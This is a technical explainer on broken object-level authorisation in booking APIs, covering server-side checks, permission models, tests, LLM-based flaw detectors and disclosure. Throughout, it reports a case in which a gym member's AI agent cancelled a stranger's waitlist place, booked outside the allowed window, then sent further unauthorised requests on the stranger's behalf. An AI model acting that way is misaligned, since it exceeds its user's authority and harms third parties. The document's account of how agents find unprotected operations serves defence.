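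MITRE ranks types of software weakness by how often they cause publicly recorded vulnerabilities and how severe those vulnerabilities are. In its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which is based on 39,080 records, missing authorisation rose from ninth place to fourth, CWE-639 rose from 30th to 24th, and incorrect authorisation was 17th. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) attributes some of the year's movements to a new method of assigning records to categories, so the rises do not prove that developers are making these mistakes more often.

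GCVE also lists 18,957 vulnerability records under missing authorisation and 5,484 under CWE-639. These totals may count some flaws more than once, because the database collects records from several sources, and they will miss others. For example, OSV's record of the stolen appointment hashes classes the flaw only as an exposure of sensitive information, so a search for authorisation failures would not find it, even though it let users delete other people's appointments.

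People who look for flaws by hand also report BOLA often. Mazon and Chen note that it was the fourth most reported type of vulnerability on HackerOne, a company through which businesses pay outsiders to find security problems. MITRE's ranking also shows how many records of each type appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and the number was zero for both missing authorisation and CWE-639. But that catalogue would be unlikely to include an attack that lost someone a place in a spin class, so the zeros are weak evidence that people leave such flaws alone.

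### What agents change

For years, the user interface has given booking systems some accidental protection. In MITRE's invoice example, the page lists only the user's own invoices, and the developer forgets that a caller can bypass the page and request any invoice number. Most customers never do this because they have no reason to, and the few who would want to need time and some technical skill.

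An agent works with the API directly. If it can obtain the schema, it has a list of every operation and the arguments each one needs, including operations that no button in the app uses. Mazon and Chen found that most of the 15 flaws in Easy!Appointments were exploitable through the API but not through the program's screens. A customer using only the screens would probably not have come across them, but an agent looking for a way to move an appointment could have done so during its ordinary work.

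Agents can also work out how to use the output of one operation in another. To cancel a stranger's reservation, a caller must first realise that the waitlist query returns the identifier that `cancelReservation` requires. Unit 42 uses language models for this sort of reasoning when it searches for BOLA. The models infer what an application is for and how its endpoints depend on each other, then generate test requests and interpret the responses. Unit 42 built its tool to find security flaws, and the gym's agent had only been asked about a class, but both use much the same abilities.

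A caller who keeps trying is even more likely to find a gap. In the invented API with 40 operations, a caller who tried three of them on another member's records would have about a 6% chance of finding one, compared with 55% for a caller who tried all 40. Few people would continue after a run of refusals, but an agent may go on to the next operation on the list.

OWASP's entry already rated BOLA easy to exploit in 2023. Agents add many callers that explore an API without having set out to attack it, on behalf of users who may not know the API exists. A provider that left a cancel operation open could once expect that only a curious or malicious programmer would find it. Now an agent trying to get a member a place in a popular class may find it by accident.

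## Server-side checks that cover every operation

A provider can organise its code to block any operation that lacks a check, which engineers call failing closed. The gym's API apparently failed open, so `cancelReservation`, which lacked a check, worked for everyone.

### Refusing by default

Under default deny, a server refuses every request that no rule specifically allows. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* advises developers to be able to justify each permission they grant. The security firm Praetorian supports default deny because developers sometimes forget to include a check.

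A policy of refusing by default does nothing for an operation that never consults the policy. The server therefore has to make every operation consult it. In the invented gym API, all requests could pass through one function, with a second function, `decide`, making every permission decision:

```
handle(request):
    caller = authenticate(request.token)
    for each operation in request:
        if rules has no entry for operation.name:
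            refuse with 403
        begin transaction
        run operation as caller
        if operation did not call decide:
            roll back and refuse with 403
        commit
```

A transaction is a group of database changes that the server can still discard before it commits them. Suppose a developer adds `cancelReservation` but forgets either to write a rule or to call `decide`. Without `handle`, the developer's usual test, in which a member books a class and then cancels it, would have passed. With `handle`, it fails with a 403, so the developer will notice the mistake the first time they try to cancel a booking.

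In the earlier calculation, a provider with 40 operations and a 2% error rate had a 55% chance of leaving at least one operation unguarded. With `handle` in place, the same error rate gives a 55% chance that at least one operation refuses everyone, a fault the team can fix before release. Rolling back restores the database, but it can't recall an email that the operation has already sent.

Default deny also doesn't protect against a rule that exists but is wrong. A developer in a hurry might get rid of the 403 by writing a rule that lets any member cancel anything. OWASP points out that adding permissions later is easier than removing ones users already have, so a new operation should start with the narrowest rule that works.

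The same default should apply when the permission code breaks. OWASP recommends denying all access if an application cannot read its security configuration. If this happens at a gym just as booking opens for a popular class, nobody can book, and the receptionists can't help. A provider could reasonably keep showing the timetable, which anyone may see. It should still refuse changes to reservations, because members can try again in ten minutes, while someone who loses a waitlist place through an unauthorised change may have to rejoin at the back.

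### One decision for every route

Most booking providers offer several ways to reach the same records, such as a website, a mobile app and a GraphQL API. If each has its own copy of the ownership test, the copies can come to differ, and what users can see then depends on how they reach the records. In GraphQL's blog example, the test first appears in a resolver, a function that supplies one field of a GraphQL response, and the developers would have to repeat it at every other entry point.

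GraphQL recommends putting the authorisation check in the business logic layer instead. This is the code that does the service's work, such as finding a post or cancelling a reservation, however the request arrives. The resolver then only calls that code. According to GraphQL Ruby, a toolkit for building these APIs, developers can test a check written in GraphQL code only by sending GraphQL queries.

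Real software sometimes checks permissions in one operation but not in a related one. GCVE (2026) describes a flaw in Statamic, a program for managing websites. The main code for entries checked the user's permissions, but the feature for viewing earlier revisions did not, so logged-in users could read revisions from collections closed to them. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48076* records a similar gap in OpenReception, which handles appointment bookings. One function for adding an appointment checks whether the chosen channel is open to the public, but the function for a new client's first appointment does not. The booking screen lists only public channels, so a patient using it would not notice the missing check.

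A shared function works best when callers must supply the information it needs. In GraphQL's example, the function that returns a draft takes the user and the post as arguments. GraphQL's documentation also suggests passing a full user record instead of a raw token, so that each route can authenticate people in its own way. The gym's equivalent would be `reservations.cancel(caller, reservationId)`, and no other function would be able to delete a reservation. If a developer added a route for smartwatches and forgot about ownership, the function would still check it.

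OWASP's *Access Control Architecture*, part of a list of requirements for secure software, calls for one well-vetted mechanism, to avoid "copy and paste or insecure alternative paths". Two other OWASP documents seem to disagree about where the mechanism belongs. The *GraphQL Cheat Sheet* accepts checks in resolvers, while the *Authorization Cheat Sheet* favours application-wide tools such as middleware, which is code that runs before every request.

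A provider can check authorisation in both middleware and business logic. Middleware handles every request but usually runs before the server has loaded the reservation, so it can confirm that a rule exists but can't test ownership. The business logic can test ownership because it has access to the record. In the gym's code, `handle` is the middleware, and the server compares the caller with the owner in `reservations.cancel`. Because all routes share `decide`, a mistake in it affects every route, but reviewers have only one function to read.

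### A permission table for the gym

The provider has to decide what the rules should be before writing them. OWASP recommends listing the types of user, the resources and the operations during design, then deciding whether to allow each combination. The table below does this for the records of member 2207. "Another member" means a customer with no special arrangement with member 2207. The agent's token distinguishes it from its user.

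| Operation | Member 2207 | Another member | Front-desk staff at this gym | Agent acting for member 2207 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View class | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book a place for member 2207 | Yes | No | Yes | If the member delegated booking |
| Put member 2207 on the waitlist | Yes | No | Yes | If the member delegated joining waitlists |
| Cancel member 2207's reservation or waitlist place | Yes | No | Yes | If the member delegated cancelling |
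| Reorder the waitlist | No | No | Yes | No |

If the server can't tell the agent from the member, the last column disappears and the agent gets everything in the first.

The "view class" permission needs to specify which fields a caller can see. Everyone may see the time, the instructor and the number of free places, but a member doesn't need the identifiers of the people ahead in the queue. If three people are ahead, the server can count them and return only the member's position, four.

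No member may reorder the waitlist, even to move their own entry, so the correct answer to Bird's question about reaching the top was "no". The agent achieved part of the same result as reordering by cancelling the first entry on the list. Anyone who can cancel other people's entries can in effect reorder the waitlist, so a provider that restricts `reorderWaitlist` but leaves `cancelReservation` open has not protected the waitlist's order.

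Staff permissions apply to one gym because the provider's database holds bookings for many gyms. Without that limit, a receptionist in Perth could cancel classes in Melbourne.

### The cancel rule

The cancel row of the table can be written as a formula. Let *u* be the person the token stands for and *r* the reservation or waitlist place. Let *G* be the set of operations that the token permits, and *D(u)* the set of gyms where *u* currently works on the front desk. Then

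allow(*u*, cancel, *r*) = (cancel ∈ *G*) ∧ [owner(*r*) = *u* ∨ gym(*r*) ∈ *D(u)*]

The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The token must permit cancelling, and the person must either own the reservation or work on the desk at its gym. An ordinary member's own login would have every member operation in *G*, while an agent's token might have only some of them. In pseudocode:

```
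rules["cancelReservation"] = function(caller, record):
    owns = caller.memberId is not empty
           and record.memberId == caller.memberId
    onDesk = record.gymId in caller.deskGyms
    return owns or onDesk

decide(caller, operation, record):
    if rules has no entry for operation: return DENY
    if operation not in caller.grants: return DENY
    if rules[operation](caller, record): return ALLOW
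    return DENY

reservations.cancel(caller, reservationId):
    record = find(reservationId)
    if decide(caller, "cancelReservation", record) != ALLOW:
        refuse with 403
    delete record
```

Suppose member 3310 is first on the waitlist for class 8841, under the identifier 51877, and member 2207 is fourth. Member 2207's agent sends `cancelReservation` with that identifier. The server looks up the token and finds member 2207, who has no desk job and whose token permits cancelling. It finds a rule for the operation, so it runs `reservations.cancel`, which loads record 51877. The record belongs to member 3310 at gym 12. The conditions come out as follows:

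- cancel ∈ *G*: true
- 3310 = 2207: false
- 12 ∈ { }: false

True ∧ (false ∨ false) is false, so `decide` returns DENY and the server sends a 403 without reaching the line that deletes the record. Member 3310 is still first and member 2207 is still fourth.

If member 2207 had given the agent a token for booking only, `decide` would have refused before comparing owners. If the agent instead tried to cancel 51906, its own user's reservation, the formula would evaluate to true and the server would delete the reservation.

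To apply the rule, the server has to take the owner's number from the stored reservation, because a caller could write 2207 in a request field for the owner. OWASP advises using only trusted system objects for these decisions. The list of desk staff should also be current.

Empty values can cause a less obvious failure. A walk-in guest's reservation may have no member number, and a program that identifies itself only with an API key has none either. Many programming languages treat two empty values as equal, so comparing the numbers alone would make that program the owner of every reservation without one. The rule above therefore checks first that the caller has a member number. GraphQL's resolver example includes the same kind of check, but the shared function that GraphQL recommends instead omits it. The shared function is safe only as long as every post has an author, which GraphQL's schema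 requires.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Developers have three common ways to express a rule like this. In role-based access control (RBAC), permission depends on a person's role, such as member or receptionist. A purely role-based cancel rule would let members and receptionists cancel reservations. Members 2207 and 3310 have the same role, so the rule would give them the same powers over record 51877 and allow the agent's request.

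To express ownership with roles alone, the provider would need a new role for each reservation. A gym with 2,000 members who each book three classes a week would need 6,000 new roles a week. OWASP calls this "role explosion" and considers RBAC poorly suited to decisions about individual records.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) compares facts about the caller, the record and the circumstances. The gym's formula mostly works this way, since it checks whether two member numbers match and whether a gym is on a list. A developer can add conditions, such as allowing cancellations only before the class starts. But someone has to keep every attribute accurate, and rules with many conditions become hard to review.

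Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) decides by following stored links between people and things. Auth0's *How Fine Grained Authorization Solves Broken Object Access Level Authorization* explains the appeal with a bank account. Comparing the caller with the owner works until the account has two owners, or an employee needs access to the accounts at one branch, or a manager needs several branches. Auth0's parent company sells software for this, so the article has a commercial interest in finding the simple comparison inadequate, but the cases are realistic. Its model for a bank translates easily to the gym:

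```
type user
type gym
  relations
    define desk: [user]
type reservation
  relations
    define gym: [gym]
    define owner: [user]
    define can_cancel: owner or desk from gym
```

The provider then stores individual facts: member 3310 owns reservation 51877, the reservation belongs to gym 12, and a receptionist called Ana works on the desk there. When member 2207's agent tries to cancel the reservation, the software looks for a link that would make `can_cancel` true. The software returns no because member 2207 neither owns the reservation nor works on the desk. For Ana, it follows the link from the reservation to the gym where she works on the desk, and returns yes.

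Family memberships best show how the models differ. A parent who books swimming lessons for a child is "another member" in the table but should be able to cancel the child's lesson. A plain role can't express this, because "parent" would have to mean the parent of a particular person. With attributes, the developer could store a list of guardians on each child's record and check whether the caller is on it. In the relationship model, the developer adds a guardian link between users and includes one more alternative in the last line. ReBAC handles long chains of such links well but is more awkward for conditions about time.

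The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends that developers use attributes and relationships rather than roles. *Access Control Architecture* requires only that the code check the caller's rights to the particular data item, and developers may still assign permissions through roles. This is enough for most gyms, where a role identifies the receptionists and an ownership check covers everyone else.

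### Policy languages and permission services

The provider can write `decide` in ordinary code or move its rules into a policy language. Cedar, an open-source example from Amazon Web Services, would express the ownership part of the rule like this:

```
permit (
  principal is Member,
  action == Action::"cancelReservation",
  resource is Reservation
)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

In a Cedar policy, the principal is the caller and the resource is the record. Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. An auditor can read the policies without reading the rest of the provider's code, and developers can change them without searching through dozens of functions.

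Cedar evaluates only the facts that the application gives it, and the application still has to call Cedar and act on the answer. Cedar also skips any policy that produces an error during evaluation. Skipping a permit policy safely leads to a refusal, but skipping a forbid policy removes a prohibition. If the gym forbids suspended members to book but some member records lack the "suspended" field, the forbid policy would fail for those members and a more general permit policy could let them in. Cedar's validator can catch most such mistakes in advance if the developers describe their data to it accurately.

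Zanzibar is a permission service that Google built for products such as Drive and YouTube and described publicly in 2019. It stores relationships as short records and answers permission queries from many applications. Several later systems follow its design, including OpenFGA, the open-source project behind Auth0's service. The gym model above uses OpenFGA's language.

A permission service of this kind keeps a second copy of facts that the booking database already holds. When member 3310 joins the waitlist, the provider has to record the ownership in both places. If the second write fails, member 3310 can't cancel their own place, which inconveniences only them. A failed removal is more serious. If the gym removes Ana from its staff list and the change never reaches the permission service, Ana can keep cancelling people's classes. Cached answers cause the same problem for a shorter time,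 so Zanzibar lets an application require an answer at least as recent as a particular change.

A separate permission service also adds a network call to each decision, and an outage in it stops bookings if the server fails closed. A provider with a few dozen operations in one program probably doesn't need one, since an ordinary function runs faster and is simpler to test. A separate service makes more sense when several programs in different languages use the same records, because each program would otherwise need its own copy of the rules.

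### A second barrier in the database

A developer might bypass `reservations.cancel` altogether and write a direct database command. OWASP recommends against relying on any single control, and the database can supply another. Row-level security is a feature that makes the database test each row before a command can read or change it. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, part of the gym's setup could look like this:

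```
ALTER TABLE reservations ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY read_rows ON reservations
  FOR SELECT USING (true);

CREATE POLICY delete_own ON reservations
  FOR DELETE
  USING (member_id = current_setting('app.member_id')::int);
```

After authenticating a request, the server sets `app.member_id` to the caller's number. The database then lets a command delete only rows with that number. With row-level security on, PostgreSQL also applies default deny to inserts, so it rejects new rows until the developers write a policy for inserting them. Receptionists would also need their own policy.

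If member 2207's agent got a deletion of 51877 past the application's checks, PostgreSQL would find no row that the command could delete, so it would report zero rows deleted without raising an error. The stranger would keep their place, but an application that ignored the count could tell the agent that the cancellation had worked.

By default, PostgreSQL doesn't apply these policies to the account that owns the table, and it never applies them to administrators with full powers. Many applications connect as the owner, so a provider's policies may have no effect until it changes the account or forces the policies on the owner too. Servers also reuse database connections to save time. If the code leaves one member's number set on a connection, the next request may run with that member's rights, so the server should set the number within each transaction.

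The policy must also match what the application does. If the gym marks reservations as cancelled instead of deleting them, cancelling is an update, and a policy on deletions won't apply. A policy on reading can also be too strict. If a member's requests could read only that member's rows, a server counting the places taken in a full class of 20 might find none and accept a 21st booking.

### Batch requests and internal programs

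OWASP's *GraphQL Cheat Sheet* describes batching, where a caller puts many operations or record identifiers into one network request. A member's agent might send one request to cancel two bookings, first the member's own and then a stranger's. A server that checked permission only for the first identifier in a request would cancel both. In the gym's code, `reservations.cancel` runs separately for each record, so the server would cancel the first booking and refuse to cancel the second.

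A limit on requests per minute misses batches for the same reason, since a gateway counts a hundred cancellations sent together as one request. OWASP suggests counting records in the application's code, capping the number of operations that can run together, or forbidding batches for sensitive records. Few members need to cancel more than two or three classes at once, so a cap would cause the gym little trouble.

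GraphQL APIs may also have a general field, often called `node`, that fetches a record directly by its identifier. OWASP warns that developers can support this unintentionally, and cites a bug report in which an API checked authorisation on the links between records but not on the records themselves.

The provider's internal programs can bypass the checks more completely, because they often connect directly to the database with full powers. One might move people off the waitlist when places open, another might send reminders, and support staff may have a console that edits any booking. OWASP recommends checking permission on every request, including those that start on the server. The waitlist program needs to change other people's records, but the provider can give it its own identity and allow it only to promote the next person.

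The riskiest arrangement is an internal cancellation service that accepts reservation numbers from the web server and trusts them because they come from inside the company's network. That service is another confused deputy. The web server should specify which member the request is for, and the service should call `decide` before deleting anything. Surapani and colleagues apply the same principle to agents. They argue for authorising each action when it happens instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

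### Booking windows, waitlist order and limits

An ownership check would not have stopped the gym's agent from booking too early, because the agent was booking for Bird with Bird's own account, and such a check does not test the date.

*AI Agent Independently Hacks Fitness Club Booking System* reports that the gym's website apparently enforced the limit but its API did not. The article wrongly places Bird first on the waitlist, when he had only reached third, but its explanation of the limit fits the other reports. A website can grey out dates that aren't open yet, but an agent can bypass the calendar by sending its own requests. OWASP accepts checks on the user's device as a convenience but says they should never decide whether to grant access.

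Business rules therefore belong on the server, in the same shared function as the ownership test:

```
reservations.create(caller, classId, memberId):
    class = find and lock(classId)
    member = find and lock(memberId)
    booking = {memberId: member.id, gymId: class.gymId}
    if decide(caller, "createReservation", booking) != ALLOW:
        refuse with 403
    if now() < class.start - 7 days:
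        refuse, giving the time when booking opens
    if upcomingBookings(member) >= 3:
        refuse, giving the limit
    if placesTaken(class) >= class.capacity:
        refuse, offering the waitlist
    insert booking
```

Suppose a gym opens booking seven days before each class. On Thursday 20 August, an agent requests a place in a class at 6 pm on Thursday 17 September. `decide` allows the request because the member is booking for themselves. The server subtracts seven days from the start of the class and gets 6 pm on 10 September, which is three weeks away, so it refuses. Including the opening time in the refusal gives the agent's model a legitimate next step, which may make it less likely to try to bypass the check.

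The time has to come from the server's clock and the gym's time zone, because a caller can send a false time. "Seven days" also needs a definition. Melbourne's clocks go forward on Sunday 4 October 2026. For a class at 6 pm the following Thursday, seven calendar days earlier is 6 pm on 1 October, but 168 hours earlier is 5 pm. If the app uses one definition and the server the other, the server could refuse an honest member's bookings for an hour without explanation.

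The booking window should apply to every operation that can put someone in a class. If the API lets members move a reservation to a different class, an agent could reserve a class that is already open and then move the reservation to one that is not. The provider can prevent this by having both operations call the same date check.

The server should also work out the waitlist order itself. `joinWaitlist` needs the class and the member, but it should not accept a position or joining time from the caller. The server can give each entry the next number in a sequence, and a member's position is then one more than the number of earlier entries still waiting. When a place opens, the server picks the waiting entry with the lowest number. Receptionists may need to make exceptions, such as restoring a member's entry after someone else removed it, and the provider can give them a separate operation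 for that.

Limits on each member can also fail when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose the gym allows three upcoming bookings, member 2207 has two, and the agent requests two different classes at once. If the server handles the requests in parallel, it may count two existing bookings for each and accept both, leaving the member with four. The pseudocode prevents this by locking the member's record, so the server checks the second request only after finishing the first, when the count is three.

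Without such limits, a caller can do a lot of harm while passing every ownership check. ThreatX's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* describes someone who reserves every available slot so that nobody else can book. Each reservation belongs to the person who made it, so there is no unauthorised access to detect. OWASP's *WSTG*, a guide to testing web software, says that the application has to stop people from exceeding such limits. The provider should count bookings per member, because a count per token would let someone with two agents take twice as many places.

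OWASP's *Business Logic Security* calls for a check that the steps of a transaction take "realistic human time", to catch automated abuse. An agent that books one permitted class in half a second would fail this check without having treated other members unfairly, unless the gym objects to automation itself. Where members may use agents, a cap on how many places each person can hold protects the others more directly than a minimum delay. Even with a cap, if several members have agents waiting when booking opens at 6 pm, those agents can fill a popular class before anyone else has loaded the page. A gym that considers this unfair would have to replace first come, first served with something like a draw.

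## Finding missing checks before an agent does

Providers can find a missing ownership check in `cancelReservation` by testing it from two accounts, but not from one. They can also search their source code for operations that lack a check found in similar ones.

### The two-account test

The provider runs this test on its own test system, with invented members and no real bookings. For cancelling, a tester would:

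1. Log in as member A, book a class and note the reservation's identifier.
2. Log in as member B, an ordinary member with no connection to A, and send `cancelReservation` with A's identifier.
3. Confirm that the server refused.
4. Read the reservation directly from the database and confirm that it hasn't changed.
5. Send the same request as member A and confirm that it works.

Step 4 matters because a server can delete a record and then return an error for some other reason. Step 5 catches a test that passes by accident. For example, if the tester mistyped the identifier, the server would reject member B's request, but it would reject member A's too.

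The tester gives member B the identifier, even if it is a long random string that B could not guess. The gym's agent apparently obtained one, so the tester should assume that other callers can too.

The tester then repeats these steps for every operation that accepts a reservation, using a new booking each time. If member B had cancelled the first booking and the tester reused it, later requests would fail with "not found", which would look like refusals and could hide more missing checks. For a waitlist, member A joins first and member B second. The tester also confirms that B is still second afterwards.

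Software can generate some of these tests. *AuthProbe* (2026) describes a scanner for recruitment software that takes an API's specification, sends requests as several users and compares the responses. On a purpose-built test system, it found every planted case of one user reading another's records, and it reported nothing on a corrected version. The paper leaves operations that change records for future work, so this version would not have tested cancelling a booking.

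### A matrix for the whole API

The permission table in the previous section already states most of the expected results. A program can turn each cell into a test:

```
for each operation in schema:
    if expected has no row for operation:
        fail the build
    for each caller in callers:
        record = new booking owned by member A
        before = copy of record from database
        response = send operation on record as caller
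        if expected[operation][caller] is REFUSE:
            require that response is a refusal
            require that the database still matches before
        else:
            require that response is a success
```

The build is the automated process that assembles and tests software before release. The list of operations comes from the API's schema because a developer who forgets an ownership check could also forget to add the operation to a handwritten list. If someone adds `transferReservation` without stating who may use it, the build fails and the provider can't release the new operation.

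The `handle` function described earlier also blocks operations with no rule. The matrix can catch an incorrect rule, such as one that lets any member cancel anything.

The table had five operations and four kinds of caller, which makes 20 tests. Adding a receptionist from another gym and a caller who hasn't logged in brings the total to 30. The invented provider with 40 operations would need 240 tests for six kinds of caller. Each new operation adds six tests, and each new kind of caller adds 40.

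Operations that take more than one identifier need extra tests. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications*, describe a flaw in Collabtive, a project management program. When a user deleted a folder, the server checked that the user belonged to the project but not that the folder belonged to it. A request naming a stranger's project and a stranger's folder would have failed, so the flaw appeared only when a request combined the user's own project with someone else's folder.

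An operation that takes *k* identifiers has 2^*k* − 2 ways to mix the caller's own records with a stranger's, so two identifiers give two mixed tests. If ten of the 40 operations take two identifiers, testing these mixtures as member B adds 20 tests, bringing the total to 260. Repeating every test for classes that are open, full and already under way would triple that to 780. At a fifth of a second each, those tests would take a little over two and a half minutes, short enough to run before every release.

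The matrix can't test an old endpoint or internal console that is missing from the schema. A developer whose build has failed can also make it pass by writing "allow" in every cell, so a second person should approve changes to the expected results. Checking those changes takes much less time than reviewing the operation's code.

### Comparing similar operations

Static analysis examines source code without running it. To find missing checks, a static tool needs a way to determine which checks should be there, and most software has no written list. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues proposed inferring the rules from programmers' habits. If code does something in 999 places out of 1,000, the exception is probably a mistake.

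They tried this on the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems. One of their checkers looked for places where the system used a memory address from an ordinary program without the routines that make this safe. In one group of functions that did the same job, 55 treated the address as unsafe and two used it directly. Across both systems, the checker found 35 security holes and raised 19 false alarms.

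An exception is stronger evidence when there are many examples to compare it with. Engler and colleagues ranked possible rules with a *z* statistic. Suppose a rule could apply in *n* places, the code follows it in *e* of them, and *p* is the proportion expected by default. Then

*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* set to 0.9, an API that checks ownership in 39 of 40 operations scores 1.58, while one that checks it in two of three scores −1.35. A program that only counted would therefore rank the gym's two refusals and one acceptance low, although they look suspicious to a person who knows what cancelling means.

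Counting is also misleading when different users need different checks. A receptionist's cancel function, for example, rightly has no ownership check. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) therefore groups the parts of a web application by the user role they seem to serve, then looks for database changes that lack a check common within the group. In 11 applications, it found 13 vulnerabilities and raised three false alarms, compared with 34 false alarms without the grouping.

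Both methods assume that developers usually include the necessary checks. Most of the API in the 2023 version of Easy!Appointments lacked object-level checks, so an operation that had one would have been the exception.

Huang and colleagues' tool, BolaRay, relies less on the majority because it infers ownership from references between database tables. If each reservation contains a number that refers to the table of members, BolaRay infers that members own reservations. It then looks for code that changes or deletes a reservation without comparing the owner with the caller. *MOCGuard* (2025), which is for Java applications, also starts from the database.

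BolaRay produced 247 reports on 25 PHP applications. The researchers judged 193 of them real and 54 (about 22%) false alarms. Of the real flaws, 178 were new, and maintainers have confirmed 155 of those. One application, SP Manager, checked ownership when a user deleted a project but not when a user updated one. The researchers blame such gaps on frequent changes to large numbers of API operations, which make it easy to overlook an operation.

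BolaRay doesn't examine code that only reads data, because it can't determine which data are confidential. It might have found the missing authorisation check on the gym's cancellations, but not a waitlist query that exposed other members' identifiers.

### Detectors that use language models

A language model can count patterns and also use the names and purposes of functions. Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ABSENTIA* on 30 access-control flaws made public since July 2025. CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used code scanners, found none of them, although Semgrep raised 6,398 alerts. An agent told to audit each application from end to end found three. It had up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and it usually stopped because it declared itself finished.

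The researchers' system, ABSENTIA, used the same model and found 19. It lists the application's routes (the addresses and methods that accept requests), then gives an agent one route at a time. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, finds the code meant to enforce it, and tries to describe a request that would violate that guarantee. A version without the written guarantees still found 18, so almost all of the improvement came from going route by route.

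ABSENTIA produced an average of 77 reports per application. A second model confirmed about half the reports in a sample, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. A provider would therefore read roughly two reports for each real problem. The median run cost $44, much less than paying someone to read the reports.

Models can also mistake a useless check for a working one. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from business software where users can delete their own access tokens. Before deleting a token, the server checks whether the caller may delete tokens belonging to its owner, but it fills in the caller as the owner instead of looking up the real one. The model the researchers used found nothing wrong with this code. With the same flaw, the gym's server would check whether member 2207 may cancel their own reservation, approve the request,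 and then delete member 3310's reservation.

FLINT lets the model flag an operation as suspect, but only an ordinary program can clear it. The model lists every place where the operation touches a stored record and quotes the lines that seem to protect it. The program then traces where the values in those lines came from and determines whether every route to the record passes through the check first.

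FLINT found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. The researchers confirmed each flaw on a local copy with two accounts, which is in effect the test described above. In 41 cases the code checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check. Huang and colleagues had thought checks on the wrong variable were rare. The two teams classify incomplete checks differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another possible reason is that popular applications have fewer unprotected operations.

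One of the 112 was in a plugin for Mattermost, a workplace chat program. The plugin checked who owned a comment before deleting or editing it, but not before restoring a deleted one. FLINT found this by comparing similar operations, much as Engler and colleagues had done 25 years earlier. Mattermost has confirmed the flaw.

Yang and colleagues also compared FLINT with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, running on the same model. They used 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code and averaged the results across projects:

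| Detector | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% |

The coding agents did better on both measures. Yang and colleagues told them which endpoint to examine, while the unguided agent in Duarte and colleagues' study had to choose where to look in applications with a median of 220 routes. The teams also used different models. These differences may explain the apparent conflict with the three flaws out of 30 that Duarte and colleagues reported.

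Providers should give a coding agent a complete list of operations and have it examine them one by one. Claude Code cost about 0.19 yuan per endpoint in this test, so checking 40 operations would cost roughly one US dollar.

### Why the code is not enough

*BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) names the lack of a reliable oracle, a way of knowing what the right result would have been, as a main obstacle to automated testing. If member B cancels member A's class and the server reports success, a testing tool still needs to know whether B was allowed to do it, because B might be A's parent or a receptionist.

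Source code often doesn't show whether a missing authorisation check is a mistake. Duarte and colleagues point out that a function returning any invoice by number would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. Similarly, a `cancelReservation` function with no ownership check would be correct in software that only receptionists use.

BolaRay infers an application's access rules, and mistakes in those inferences cause false alarms. In WeBid, an auction program, it correctly inferred that sellers own their auctions, but it then flagged other users' ability to change an auction's current bid, which they need in order to bid. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) criticises BolaRay for relying on predefined ownership models that don't always fit real applications.

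Repairing the code raises the same problem. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models fixed an average of 38% of 46 real flaws in a single attempt, and 66% with simple help finding the relevant code and learning from failed fixes. It names inferring each application's intended policy as the next step.

A provider can ask the people who run the service what the rules are, so it doesn't need to infer its own policy. Once they fill in the permission table, a tool can compare the code with it. The table is therefore useful even to a provider that never builds the full matrix.

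### When an outsider finds a gap

Everything above takes place on the provider's own system or on a private copy, and a gym member and their agent have neither. Unless the provider has permitted testing, the member and agent should stop as soon as they suspect that an operation would accept someone else's record. They don't need to prove it, only to tell the provider that the waitlist response contains other people's reservation identifiers and that cancelling seems to require nothing else. The provider can then run the two-account test itself in a few minutes.

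The report should name the operation, explain why it looks unprotected, and give the time of the requests and the account that sent them, so that the provider can find them in its logs. It should leave out other customers' details as far as possible. If the agent has already changed someone's booking, the user should tell the provider and the gym immediately so that staff can restore it properly. The gym's agent instead tried to put the stranger back by sending more requests on that person's behalf, which it also had no permission to do.

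Researchers take steps to avoid harming real users. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) used only published reports of flaws that companies had already fixed. Huang and colleagues reported flaws through the affected organisations' security addresses and forms, and promised not to publish them until developers had dealt with them.

People who report flaws should also check their findings before sending them. Duarte and colleagues did not forward ABSENTIA's additional findings to maintainers, because large numbers of unvetted reports would waste volunteers' time. Anyone whose agent offers to email a provider a list of suspected flaws should likewise check them first.

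Fixes can take months. The maintainer of Easy!Appointments confirmed Unit 42's findings within seven weeks, but had not released a fix when the researchers asked about progress the following April. A development version with the fixes appeared 20 days later, and the production version came out about ten and a half months after the first report. A commercial provider that receives such a report about cancellations can switch off that operation for members the same day and ask them to cancel at the front desk until the check is in place.

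## Limiting what the agent's credential can do

If the gym's agent had used a token that allowed only booking, and the server had checked the token's permissions, the agent could not have removed a stranger from the waitlist. Limiting a credential can therefore reduce the damage from a flaw that the provider hasn't found yet.

### Passwords, API keys and delegated tokens

The easiest way to let an agent book classes is to give it the member's login. The agent's runtime signs in with the password or reuses the session cookie, a string that a website stores in the browser to keep the member signed in. The agent can then do anything the member can, such as cancelling classes, changing the account's email address or buying a ten-class pass with the stored card. A password is riskier than a cookie because it lasts until someone changes it, and people reuse passwords on other sites.

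Often the customer can't give an agent a restricted token because the provider doesn't offer one. A gym's website and app get their data from an API, but the provider may have written it only for its own software and not opened it to outsiders. An agent can still learn this private API by recording the requests a browser sends when someone books a class, then sending similar ones with the member's cookie. However, the provider may forbid automated use in its terms, and it can change an operation without telling anyone.

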